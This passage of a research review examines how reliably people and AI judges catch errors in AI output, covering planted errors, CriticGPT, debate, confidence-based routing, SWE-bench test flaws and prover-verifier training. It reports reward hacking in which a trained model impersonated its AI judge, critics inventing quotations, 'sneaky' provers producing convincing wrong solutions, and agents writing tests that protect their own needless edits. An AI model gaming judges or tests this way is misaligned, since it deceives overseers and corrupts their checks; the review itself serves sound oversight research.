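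Simulation was also unusually easy here because the researchers could look up whether a television had 8K resolution. The chatbot's words don't change the television, so the simulator can ignore them. But a program's consequences depend on the program itself, and a model that predicts them by reading the code could be misled by the same convincing error as a human reviewer.

### Planted errors

A team can also plant errors in its reviewers' normal work to check continually whether they are paying attention. The resulting false approval rate is only a rough estimate. If a reviewer approves 17 of 20 planted errors, the rate is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 97%.

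Projects that pay people online to label data use a similar check. In the hurried part of their test, Pang and colleagues made one in ten questions a catch question that anyone who tried could answer in 45 seconds. They removed anyone who got fewer than half of these right in a round. Readers answered 84% of the catch questions correctly but only 48% of the real ones. Easy planted errors can therefore help identify reviewers who have stopped trying, but reviewers who catch them may still miss many real errors.

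Planted errors might also make reviewers more alert, since people overlook what they rarely find. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and that the earlier reviewer, with a d′ of 2, wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The best threshold lets through about 9 of the 10 errors. If the team plants 100 more errors and the reviewer adjusts to the new share of wrong outputs, the best threshold lets through between 5 and 6 of the original 10. The team would catch three or four more real errors, but the reviewer would judge 100 extra outputs and wrongly reject about 17 more correct ones.

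Reviewers may not adjust like this unless someone tells them what they missed. Beck and colleagues showed half of their participants three wrong figures at the start and the other half three correct ones, without telling them which were wrong. The two groups then judged the next seven figures about equally well. Errors were also common in those seven, so the experiment didn't test rare errors. But the only remedy that helped in Wolfe's search experiments combined frequent targets with feedback.

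### Auditing whether people understand what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies developing advanced AI. Unlike planted errors, which test single decisions, these audits would test whether anyone understands the finished work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or software, study it, and question the people responsible at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to answer the questions.

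For each important aspect, at least one of them would have to show that they understood it when they approved it. They would need to know the design and the behaviour of the code thoroughly, but wouldn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had learned what they were missing. Repeated failures could force it to withdraw earlier releases.

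A company could discover a widespread problem without auditing everything. The chance that n random audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is the share of work that would fail. If f is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If f is 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Each audit needs auditors with expert knowledge of the company's systems, so 90 audits could be expensive.

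The prospect of an audit might also make people review more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. But people might cram before the meeting, and auditors who depend on the company for income or access might be reluctant to fail anyone. A developer can also explain a design well and still have missed the line of code that lets an attacker in.

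Nobody has yet tried these audits, and the paper acknowledges that its grading criteria need work. It proposes a pilot at a leading AI company in which a failed audit wouldn't oblige the company to stop anything. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise includes testing what the companies' staff understand.

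## Does help from another AI make reviewers more accurate?

Help from another AI lets reviewers find more errors, but reviewers also tend to believe the AI when it is wrong. In the most detailed experiment, people judged doubtful cases significantly better only when they saw the evidence an AI assistant had collected but not its verdict. That benefit disappeared after people had practised the task.

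A second AI is meant to help by identifying possible faults, which should be easier for a reviewer to confirm than to find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should open files only from the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's version checked whether a file's path started with `/safedir`. A second model identified the fault that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reviewer who had missed this could confirm it in seconds, because `/safedir-old/passwords.txt` also starts with `/safedir`. But a reviewer who accepts such a criticism without testing it is only giving another quick approval to an AI output.

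Help of this kind is already common. At the software company that tripled its output, for example, AI came to review most pull requests.

### Critics for summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to write as many criticisms as they could of summaries of long texts. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight criticisms from a language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The writers of some summaries had hidden a flaw in them. People who saw the model's criticisms found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people working alone, and took only slightly longer.

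The writers of these misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. The valid share was almost the same without help (73%) and with it (71%). But people wrote more criticisms with help, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones from about 0.23 to about 0.39. On summaries that a model had written, people found something to criticise 78% of the time with help and 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with help. Those summaries had no gold label, so it isn't clear how much of the drop was justified.

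McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, from a version of GPT-4. Contractors planted subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could judge whether a critique found it, not only how convincing it sounded.

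For comparison, other contractors reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review, so these were not quick approvals. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs. The researchers think this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and partly because some didn't know the software libraries involved. The contractors who planted the bugs tried to choose bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed, so the test didn't obviously favour CriticGPT.

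However, CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. To control this, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques per program and picked the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

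A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but raise more false alarms. Raising λ is therefore much like lowering the critic's threshold for reporting a bug.

The researchers also compared people and critic on code where an earlier contractor had already noticed a natural bug.

| | Coverage of serious faults | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
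| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Contractors who had help started with CriticGPT's comments already in the form. They often kept or deleted these comments but less often added their own, which may be why their reviews covered no more faults than CriticGPT's did alone.

According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a second contractor preferred critiques written by a person with AI help to those written by a person alone more than 60% of the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that contractors sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about a bug the AI had invented. The study couldn't measure how often this led people to reject correct code, because every program in its main tests contained a known bug.

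McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer and the critique together, and in 24% of those cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave such a low rating 6% of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only the answers that the critic had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of all the answers, these cases would make up 6% of the total. There was also no gold label to show whether the lower ratings were right.

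### Debate

A reviewer who hears only one critic has little protection against a convincing mistake. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and try to expose each other's errors. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on hard questions from QuALITY, the reading test described earlier. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. After three rounds, human judges who had not seen the story chose between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

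Judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. With a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges were right 78% of the time. The researchers limited both kinds of transcript to 900 words, so extra text doesn't explain the higher accuracy after debates.

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. In debates, greater persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more, perhaps because true claims were easier to support with quotations. The judges in this part were AI models, so people might respond differently. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that letting human judges question the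 debaters had little effect on accuracy.

The 88% probably overstates how accurate an ordinary reviewer would be with help from debate. Khan and colleagues kept 21 of their 30 judges after a test phase, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. The judges also couldn't read the story, so every genuine quotation gave them new information. A reviewer who already has the whole text or program has less to learn, and in earlier experiments, debate helped little when judges had the same information as the debaters.

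### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Another approach is to let the AI judge the cases it is confident about and ask people about the rest. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by checking whether 1,918 sentences from the company's chatbot were factually accurate. They treated the majority verdict of three people with special training in fact-checking as the correct answer.

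The researchers trained a model to break a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted results. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority. For example, if 20 of the 33 remaining runs called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

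The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual participants, recruited online, were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of several participants raised this to 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%), still below the model. But the majority vote was more accurate than the model on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%.

The model must have been right on about 92.4% of the other sentences, which made up 85.4% of the total. The accuracy of the combined system follows from these figures:

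0.854 × 92.4% + 0.146 × 71.3% = 89.3%

This is 1.6 points better than the model alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

The method's combined accuracy also could not exceed about 93.5%, even if people judged all of the doubtful sentences perfectly, because the model was confident but wrong on about 125 sentences that no person would see.

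### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested nine forms of help, each with about 72 participants, while a similar group worked without help. One form showed only the model's search results, and another added the quotations the model had selected as evidence. Six combined the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence in different ways. The ninth was a short debate that showed one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate".

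Only search results with selected evidence significantly improved accuracy on the doubtful sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3% for individual judgements (p = 0.023). With nine independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in five, so this isn't firm evidence by itself. The pattern is clearer when the results are split by whether the model's own verdict was right.

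| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 1.0 | −0.6 |

The 45% is calculated from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. The last two columns are calculated by applying the earlier formulas to how often people reached the same verdict as the model. Sensitivity here is how well people separated the model's correct verdicts from its mistakes, and a lower threshold means they agreed with it more readily.

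Showing people the model's reasoning and verdict mostly made them agree with it more, whether or not it was right. Their accuracy rose about 15 points when the model was right and fell about 16 when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence made them better at telling whether the model was right or wrong. Their accuracy improved slightly when the model was wrong, which could easily be chance, but there was no sign of harm.

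People also relied too much on the model when they saw its verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. Seeing the verdict alone had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. Debates and plain search results made no clear difference in either case, so people may have ignored them. The debates contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help.

Warnings didn't prevent this. The researchers told participants in the tutorial that the assistant made mistakes, and repeated on the display that it could be misleading. In another test, they offered double pay to anyone who was right on at least 80% of their sentences. People who saw the reasoning and verdict were still significantly less accurate where the model was wrong than people who were offered the same bonus but had no help.

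The average effect of such help depends on how often the assistant is right. If a is that share, then:

accuracy with help = a × accuracy when it is right + (1 − a) × accuracy when it is wrong

The model was right on 60.5% of the doubtful sentences. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, showing the verdict would be the better option if the model were right more than about 74% of the time. At 90%, people who saw the verdict would score about 82%, those who saw only evidence about 78%, and those without help about 70%. A company that looked only at the average would choose to show the verdict, even though people made more errors with it when the model was wrong. The model alone would score 90%, so human review would lower accuracy.

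In another round, the majority vote of people who saw search results and evidence was 84.5% accurate on the doubtful sentences, which raised combined accuracy to 91.3%. But people from earlier rounds could take part, and practice probably accounts for some of the gain. When the researchers later retested the same pool, individual accuracy without help on the doubtful sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

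People took longer per sentence with each of the nine forms of help than without help, and longest when they saw only search results. The extra time may be a good sign if they were reading the sources, but it makes this kind of help a poor fit for approvals that people give in seconds.

### When the judge is an AI

Two 2026 studies examined AI judges but included no human reviewers. Their results show what can go wrong when a company replaces the human reviewer with a model, but not how people would behave.

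In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. When the model trained against the judge alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward instead of getting better at the task. Well before the end of training, nearly all of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

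In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts continued to track correctness for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The difference at the peak is small, but the stability afterwards matters more because developers without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

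The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials its critiques grew long, and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of 50 to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. They told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did. With a much weaker judge, the critic often made up quotations. The researchers also cite a concurrent study by Wells and others in which debate training raised accuracy but made reward hacking worse.

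An AI judge can also become too strict. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 4,551 judgements from five AI overseers on 19 restaurant recommendations. Each recommended restaurant either met all of a user's requirements or failed exactly one. When it failed one, the overseer always had a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied only the account of how the assistant reached its recommendation, from no account to a detailed record stating that the assistant had checked every requirement.

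Overseers rejected about 99% or more of the faulty recommendations at every level of detail in the record, but the share of sound recommendations they wrongly rejected rose from 39% with no record to 60% with a detailed one. Since they still caught nearly every error, they seem to have become stricter rather than worse at telling sound recommendations from faulty ones, though that ability is hard to measure precisely when almost no errors get through. In 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty, a detailed record would prevent about 7 wrong approvals and cause about 105 wrong rejections compared with no record.

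These figures come from a version in which the overseers weren't shown which restaurant each review described. Labeling each review with its restaurant cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. Even with the labels, three of the five overseers rejected more correct recommendations as the record became more detailed. The other two, both from Anthropic, changed little. The overseer with the most false rejections, a model from Alibaba, had an average reported confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so its confidence would be almost useless for deciding which cases to send to a person.

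### Shared blind spots

Even reviewers who check every criticism carefully get no help with faults the critic misses. This is more worrying when the critic resembles the model that wrote the output, because similar training may have given both the same misconceptions.

In the earlier invented example, reviewers approved 36 of 80 wrong programs. Suppose a critic points out the fault in 56 of the 80, and reviewers then reject all 56. If the critic's 24 misses are unrelated to the reviewers' misses, reviewers will still approve about 11 wrong programs, a false approval rate of 14%. If the critic misses only programs that the reviewers would also have approved, reviewers will approve all 24, a rate of 30%. The critic's catch rate is the same in both cases.

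The available evidence suggests that people and models make some of the same mistakes. In the study by Jain and colleagues, participants were less accurate on sentences that the model got wrong, even when they hadn't seen its output. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, people were also less likely to refuse the commands that the classifier missed.

Less is known about errors that a model shares with its critic. Saunders and colleagues used the same model to write and criticise some of the summaries, and its criticisms still helped people find flaws, so a model can detect at least some of its own mistakes. But they also found signs that models can recognise a flawed answer without being able to describe the flaw. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and the model it judged had similar designs and training data, and that an overseer and a much stronger model might fail in different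 ways.

Common test sets make it hard to detect mistakes that human reviewers and AI critics both miss. CriticGPT's tests used bugs that people had planted and natural bugs that a contractor had already noticed. A natural mistake that both the contractor and the critic overlooked would appear in neither set. To find such mistakes, researchers would need gold labels for outputs from normal use. They could then measure how often the critic misses the same errors as reviewers, and whether a critic from a different developer misses fewer of them.

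A different experiment would test whether an assistant's help mainly persuades reviewers or gives them information they check. Researchers would take outputs already known to be correct or wrong and randomly show each reviewer no help, a correct assessment or a mistaken one. Correct assessments should raise accuracy in either case. Mistaken ones should lower it if the help mainly persuades, but have little or no effect if reviewers check it. Jain and colleagues split their results by whether the assistant was right, which is a good start, but the cases it gets wrong also tend to be harder for people. Showing different assessments of the same output removes that difference. To work out whether the assistant helps overall, the researchers would still need to know how often it is wrong in normal use.

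## Can automatic checks take the place of human approval?

Automatic checks can replace human approval only for qualities that someone has specified correctly. Code can pass its tests without being good enough to accept. Experienced developers who carefully reviewed AI-written changes that had passed such tests would have rejected about half of them. Checks can also be too strict. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in one popular coding benchmark are broken, partly because their tests reject correct code.

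### What each kind of check establishes

| Check | How it works | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones | The program gives the expected results on those inputs |
| Static analysis | Searches the code for risky patterns, or traces how data moves through it, without running it | The tool found nothing that its rules describe |
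| Formal proof | Turns a claim about the program into logic, then shows that it holds for every input or finds an input that breaks it | The claim is true, if the logic matches the real program and computer |

The program in the first section passed two tests, although it returned the second-to-last item of a sorted list instead of the second-largest value. A scanner would find nothing dangerous in it, and a proof could show that it never crashes on a list of two or more numbers. All three results would be correct, but the program would still be wrong whenever the largest value appears twice. If someone had specified the answer as "the second-to-last item after sorting", they could prove the faulty program correct. A proof can cover inputs nobody tried, but it can't show that the specification matches what the user wanted.

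A test that doesn't state the expected result will usually fail only if the code crashes. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, classified 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests from five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained only weak checks of the result or no explicit checks. The classification relied on the form of the code, so it may have missed some checks. Still, the presence of a test file is poor evidence that anyone verified a change.

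Agents can write good tests, though. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) used mutation testing, which makes small changes to working code and counts how many the tests catch. By this measure, Claude's tests were no weaker than human-written ones. For at least one of the projects studied, outsiders don't know how much people guided or rewrote Claude's tests.

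### When careful reviewers are stricter than tests

The best evidence on what tests miss comes from a March 2026 study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent reads a description of each problem and changes the project's code to fix it. Hidden tests then check whether the problem is gone and other features still work.

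METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they would in real life, and didn't tell them which changes an AI had written. The AI-written changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

Maintainers can disagree about good work, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when tests did.

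The 68% is based on only 47 human-written changes, so its 95% interval is about 54% to 80%. METR's margins don't include this uncertainty. An adjusted rate of 50% could therefore be anywhere from about 43% to 63%, but maintainers would reject a large share of the changes at either end of that range.

METR sorted the rejections by main reason. Some changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers flagged more of its passing changes for not fixing the problem. The later move from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

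Tests of a program's behaviour can't detect verbose code. They could in principle detect the other two faults, so a rejection on those grounds means that either the tests missed a fault or the maintainer was wrong. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic tests, and nobody checked their verdicts against a further gold label. Minor complaints can't explain the whole gap. Even when METR counted as passing every change that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models scored only about half as well as on the tests.

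Tests overlook unneeded edits. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found 2,717 of them in 6,724 changes that had solved their tasks. The agents' own tests were an unreliable guide to removing these edits, because an agent can write a test that requires its own unnecessary code. Of the 2,717 edits, 617 couldn't be undone without failing those tests.

METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. It doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable changes, and it believes better instructions could fix many of the problems. Newer models may also do better.

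These maintainers were stricter than the tests, while the people described in earlier sections merged agents' code within minutes. The difference is probably due to how carefully each group reviewed the code. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, and they had no personal interest in seeing the changes merged. Using tests in place of such careful reviews would lower the standard, though good tests might be an improvement on merging after four minutes.

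### When tests reject correct work

A test can also require something that the task never mentioned. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. The tests required a particular way of writing the solution in 35.5% of the 138 problems and checked for features missing from the description in 18.8%.

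One task asked for a tool that draws diagrams of programs to show the types of their variables. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task. A solution that did everything the user wanted would fail unless the model happened to pick that name.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a model often failed, where faulty tests should be more common. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, though the unaudited problems may have flaws too. When maintainers reviewed a small sample of changes that had failed the tests for METR, they found a valid change for only 1 of 27 problems. That sample wasn't random, and many of the changes probably failed because they were wrong.

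Faulty tests cause a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose that 80 of 500 problems have tests that no reasonable solution can pass. A model that solves half of the other 420 fails 290 problems, 28% of them because of bad tests. A model that solves 95% of the 420 fails 101, 79% of them because of bad tests. At that point, the benchmark is a poor guide to what the model still gets wrong.

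A model may also pass a faulty test for the wrong reason. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered nearly impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized a required parameter from the project's published release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions.

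OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 (27.4% of all public tasks), while a separate review by engineers confirmed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

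The best models had already reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least 10 points of that score must have come from broken ones. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed. The engineers judged this to be the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models aren't to blame for their failures, but it also reported problems that make models look better. Developers can repair overly strict tests instead of discarding them. When a rewritten solution behaves the same as the original but fails the tests, *SWE-ABS* (2026) has an AI agent revise the tests until both versions pass.

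### What security scanners miss

A security scanner also finds only what its rules describe. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, compared standard scanners with a formal method on AI-written code. Many of the programs they collected contained a line like this one, which reserves memory for n whole numbers in the language C:

`int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));`

Each number normally takes up 4 bytes, so storing n numbers takes n × 4 bytes. In 32-bit arithmetic, a result that reaches 2³² starts again from zero. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the program needs 4,294,967,300 bytes, but the calculation gives 4. The program then tries to write more than a billion numbers into space for one, which corrupts other memory. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, can find such an n by searching for a value where n × 4 comes out smaller than n.

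The researchers had five models write 250 programs, and their own analyser, COBALT, used Z3 to prove flaws in 90 of them. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, flagged none of the 90. Six scanners together flagged two, both because of a risky function other than the flaw COBALT had proved. When the researchers asked the models to review the security of 89 of these programs, with each model reviewing code it had written, the models recognised 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable.

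Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind COBALT, and the comparison favours their product. The test could reveal flaws that CodeQL missed but not flaws that COBALT missed, because COBALT had selected the 90 programs.

"Proven" also has a narrow meaning here. In the example above, Z3 shows that some value of n would make the calculation overflow if n could be anything and the arithmetic were 32-bit. It doesn't show that an attacker could choose n. Most current computers would do this multiplication in 64 bits, where that value causes no overflow. CodeQL's rules look for a path from untrusted input to a risky calculation, and a short function may not contain one. Reporting nothing may therefore have been correct by CodeQL's own specification.

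Another 22 of the 90 programs were in Python, whose ordinary whole numbers don't overflow, and the paper doesn't explain what Z3 proved about them. Some of the flaws are certainly real, because the researchers picked seven findings to attack and six of the attacks worked, four through memory faults. But that doesn't show how many of the 90 programs an attacker could exploit.

The 78.7% has a different problem, because the models reviewed only vulnerable programs. One model flagged all 17 of its own programs, which could mean that it is excellent at spotting vulnerabilities or that it flags everything. The models' sensitivity (d′) would be zero if they also flagged 78.7% of safe programs, but about 1.6 if they flagged only 20% of them.

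The comparison also used just 50 prompts, all for security-sensitive code, and models that are now old. It is good evidence that a clean scan can't rule out flaws outside the scanner's rules, but it doesn't show that a model's review is more accurate overall. Telling the models to write secure code reduced the share of programs that COBALT flagged from 64.8% to 60.8%, a small gain like the one on SusVibes. A separate review may help more, if it doesn't raise too many false alarms.

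### Does training on correctness make work harder to check?

Developers can use automatic checks to train models as well as to judge their work. Rewarding a model for correct answers avoids training it to persuade people, but it also doesn't train the model to be clear.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers asked 75 people to judge solutions from before and after training, half of which were correct. People had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. They judged the trained model's solutions less accurately and more slowly, especially on problems that the model couldn't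 reliably solve.

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. The prover sometimes plays a "helpful" role, in which it should write convincing correct solutions, and sometimes a "sneaky" one, in which it should write convincing wrong ones. The training repeats two steps:

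1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using examples that include the prover's earlier attempts in both roles.
2. The prover trains against this verifier. A solution that scores above average by some amount v earns v if it is correct or wrong as its role requires, and −v if it isn't. Any other solution earns −1.

The goal is a verifier that rarely rejects helpful solutions or approves sneaky ones. If even a small model can check a solution, a hurried person may be able to as well.

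Over several rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People also got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were correct. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness. But that model solved more problems than the one trained to write solutions that are easy to check, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

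The method needs known correct answers for training, and the researchers tested it only on easy maths. Solutions became hard to follow when the verifier was as large as the prover or 10,000 times smaller. In a pilot with ten people, the sneaky solutions seemed to become harder to catch in later rounds, but participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or fatigue may have affected the result. If the result holds, the training also produces a model that is good at misleading people, which could be useful for testing reviewers but dangerous elsewhere.

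*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes using two models to avoid the loss of accuracy. The first trains only to be correct, and the second, a "translator", learns to rewrite the first model's solutions in a form that is easy to check. The aim is to let less capable AI systems check the solutions, but hurried people may find them harder to check.

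Kirchner and colleagues found that people judged a model's solutions less accurately after correctness training than before it. In the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, models trained on correctness misled reviewers much less than models trained to win approval. These findings are compatible, because correctness training could make solutions harder to judge than they were originally and still leave them less misleading than approval training does.

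The studies also treated unclear answers differently. In the passage task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the control model for its choice of answer but not its explanation. Its explanations were often unconvincing, and reviewers tended to say they were unsure. Wen and colleagues counted this as a rejection, so poor explanations helped keep the false approval rate down. The judges in the maths study had to choose between true and false, so a confusing solution could lead them to approve wrong answers as well as reject correct ones.

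For programs, the explanation may be that tests run the same code the reviewer reads, whereas a maths grader checks only the final number, not the working. It may also have helped that Wen and colleagues' reviewers had ten minutes and could run the code. They became more confident and better calibrated when they judged programs from the model trained on correctness. No one seems to have tested these explanations separately, for example by giving people different amounts of time to judge the same solutions.

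### Combining checks with review

Reviewers can often judge a test faster than the code it covers. A good test for a bug fix fails on the old code and passes on the new code, which shows that the change had some effect. *ADAPT* (2026) uses an AI agent to generate such tests for pull requests. The researchers checked a sample by hand to see whether each test captured a meaningful change in behaviour and would catch the old fault if it returned. Reviewers could ask the same questions before approving a change.

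In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026), developers responsible for the code strongly preferred AI-written fixes that came with a test reproducing the bug, because the test made them more confident in the fix. That confidence may be misplaced if the agent misunderstood the request and wrote the same mistake into both the code and the test. To catch this, someone can work out the expected result from the original request before seeing the code or the test. For performance fixes, Qi and colleagues recommend a measurement that maintainers can rerun.

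When an AI reviewer reports a security flaw, it can also supply an input that should trigger the flaw, which a person or program can then test. Triggering the flaw confirms it without anyone having to trust the AI's judgement, but a serious warning still needs investigation if the input fails.

Tests can also fail correct work, so reviewers need a way to challenge a failed result. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, engineers judged each task before they saw the automatic analysis. The same order would suit ordinary reviews, since people often defer to an AI's assessment after seeing it.

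Checks can also make reviewers less careful, because they leave fewer faults to find. In the earlier example with 120 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, suppose that tests remove 60 of the wrong programs and none of the correct ones. The share of correct programs rises from 60% to 86%. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.41 who wants to make as few mistakes as possible would then approve about 14 of the 20 remaining wrong programs, or 71%. Without tests, the reviewer would approve only 34% of the wrong programs, but that is about 27 of the 80, so the tests still help. If a missed fault could do serious damage, though, the reviewer should keep the stricter threshold used without tests, which would let through only about 7 of the 20.
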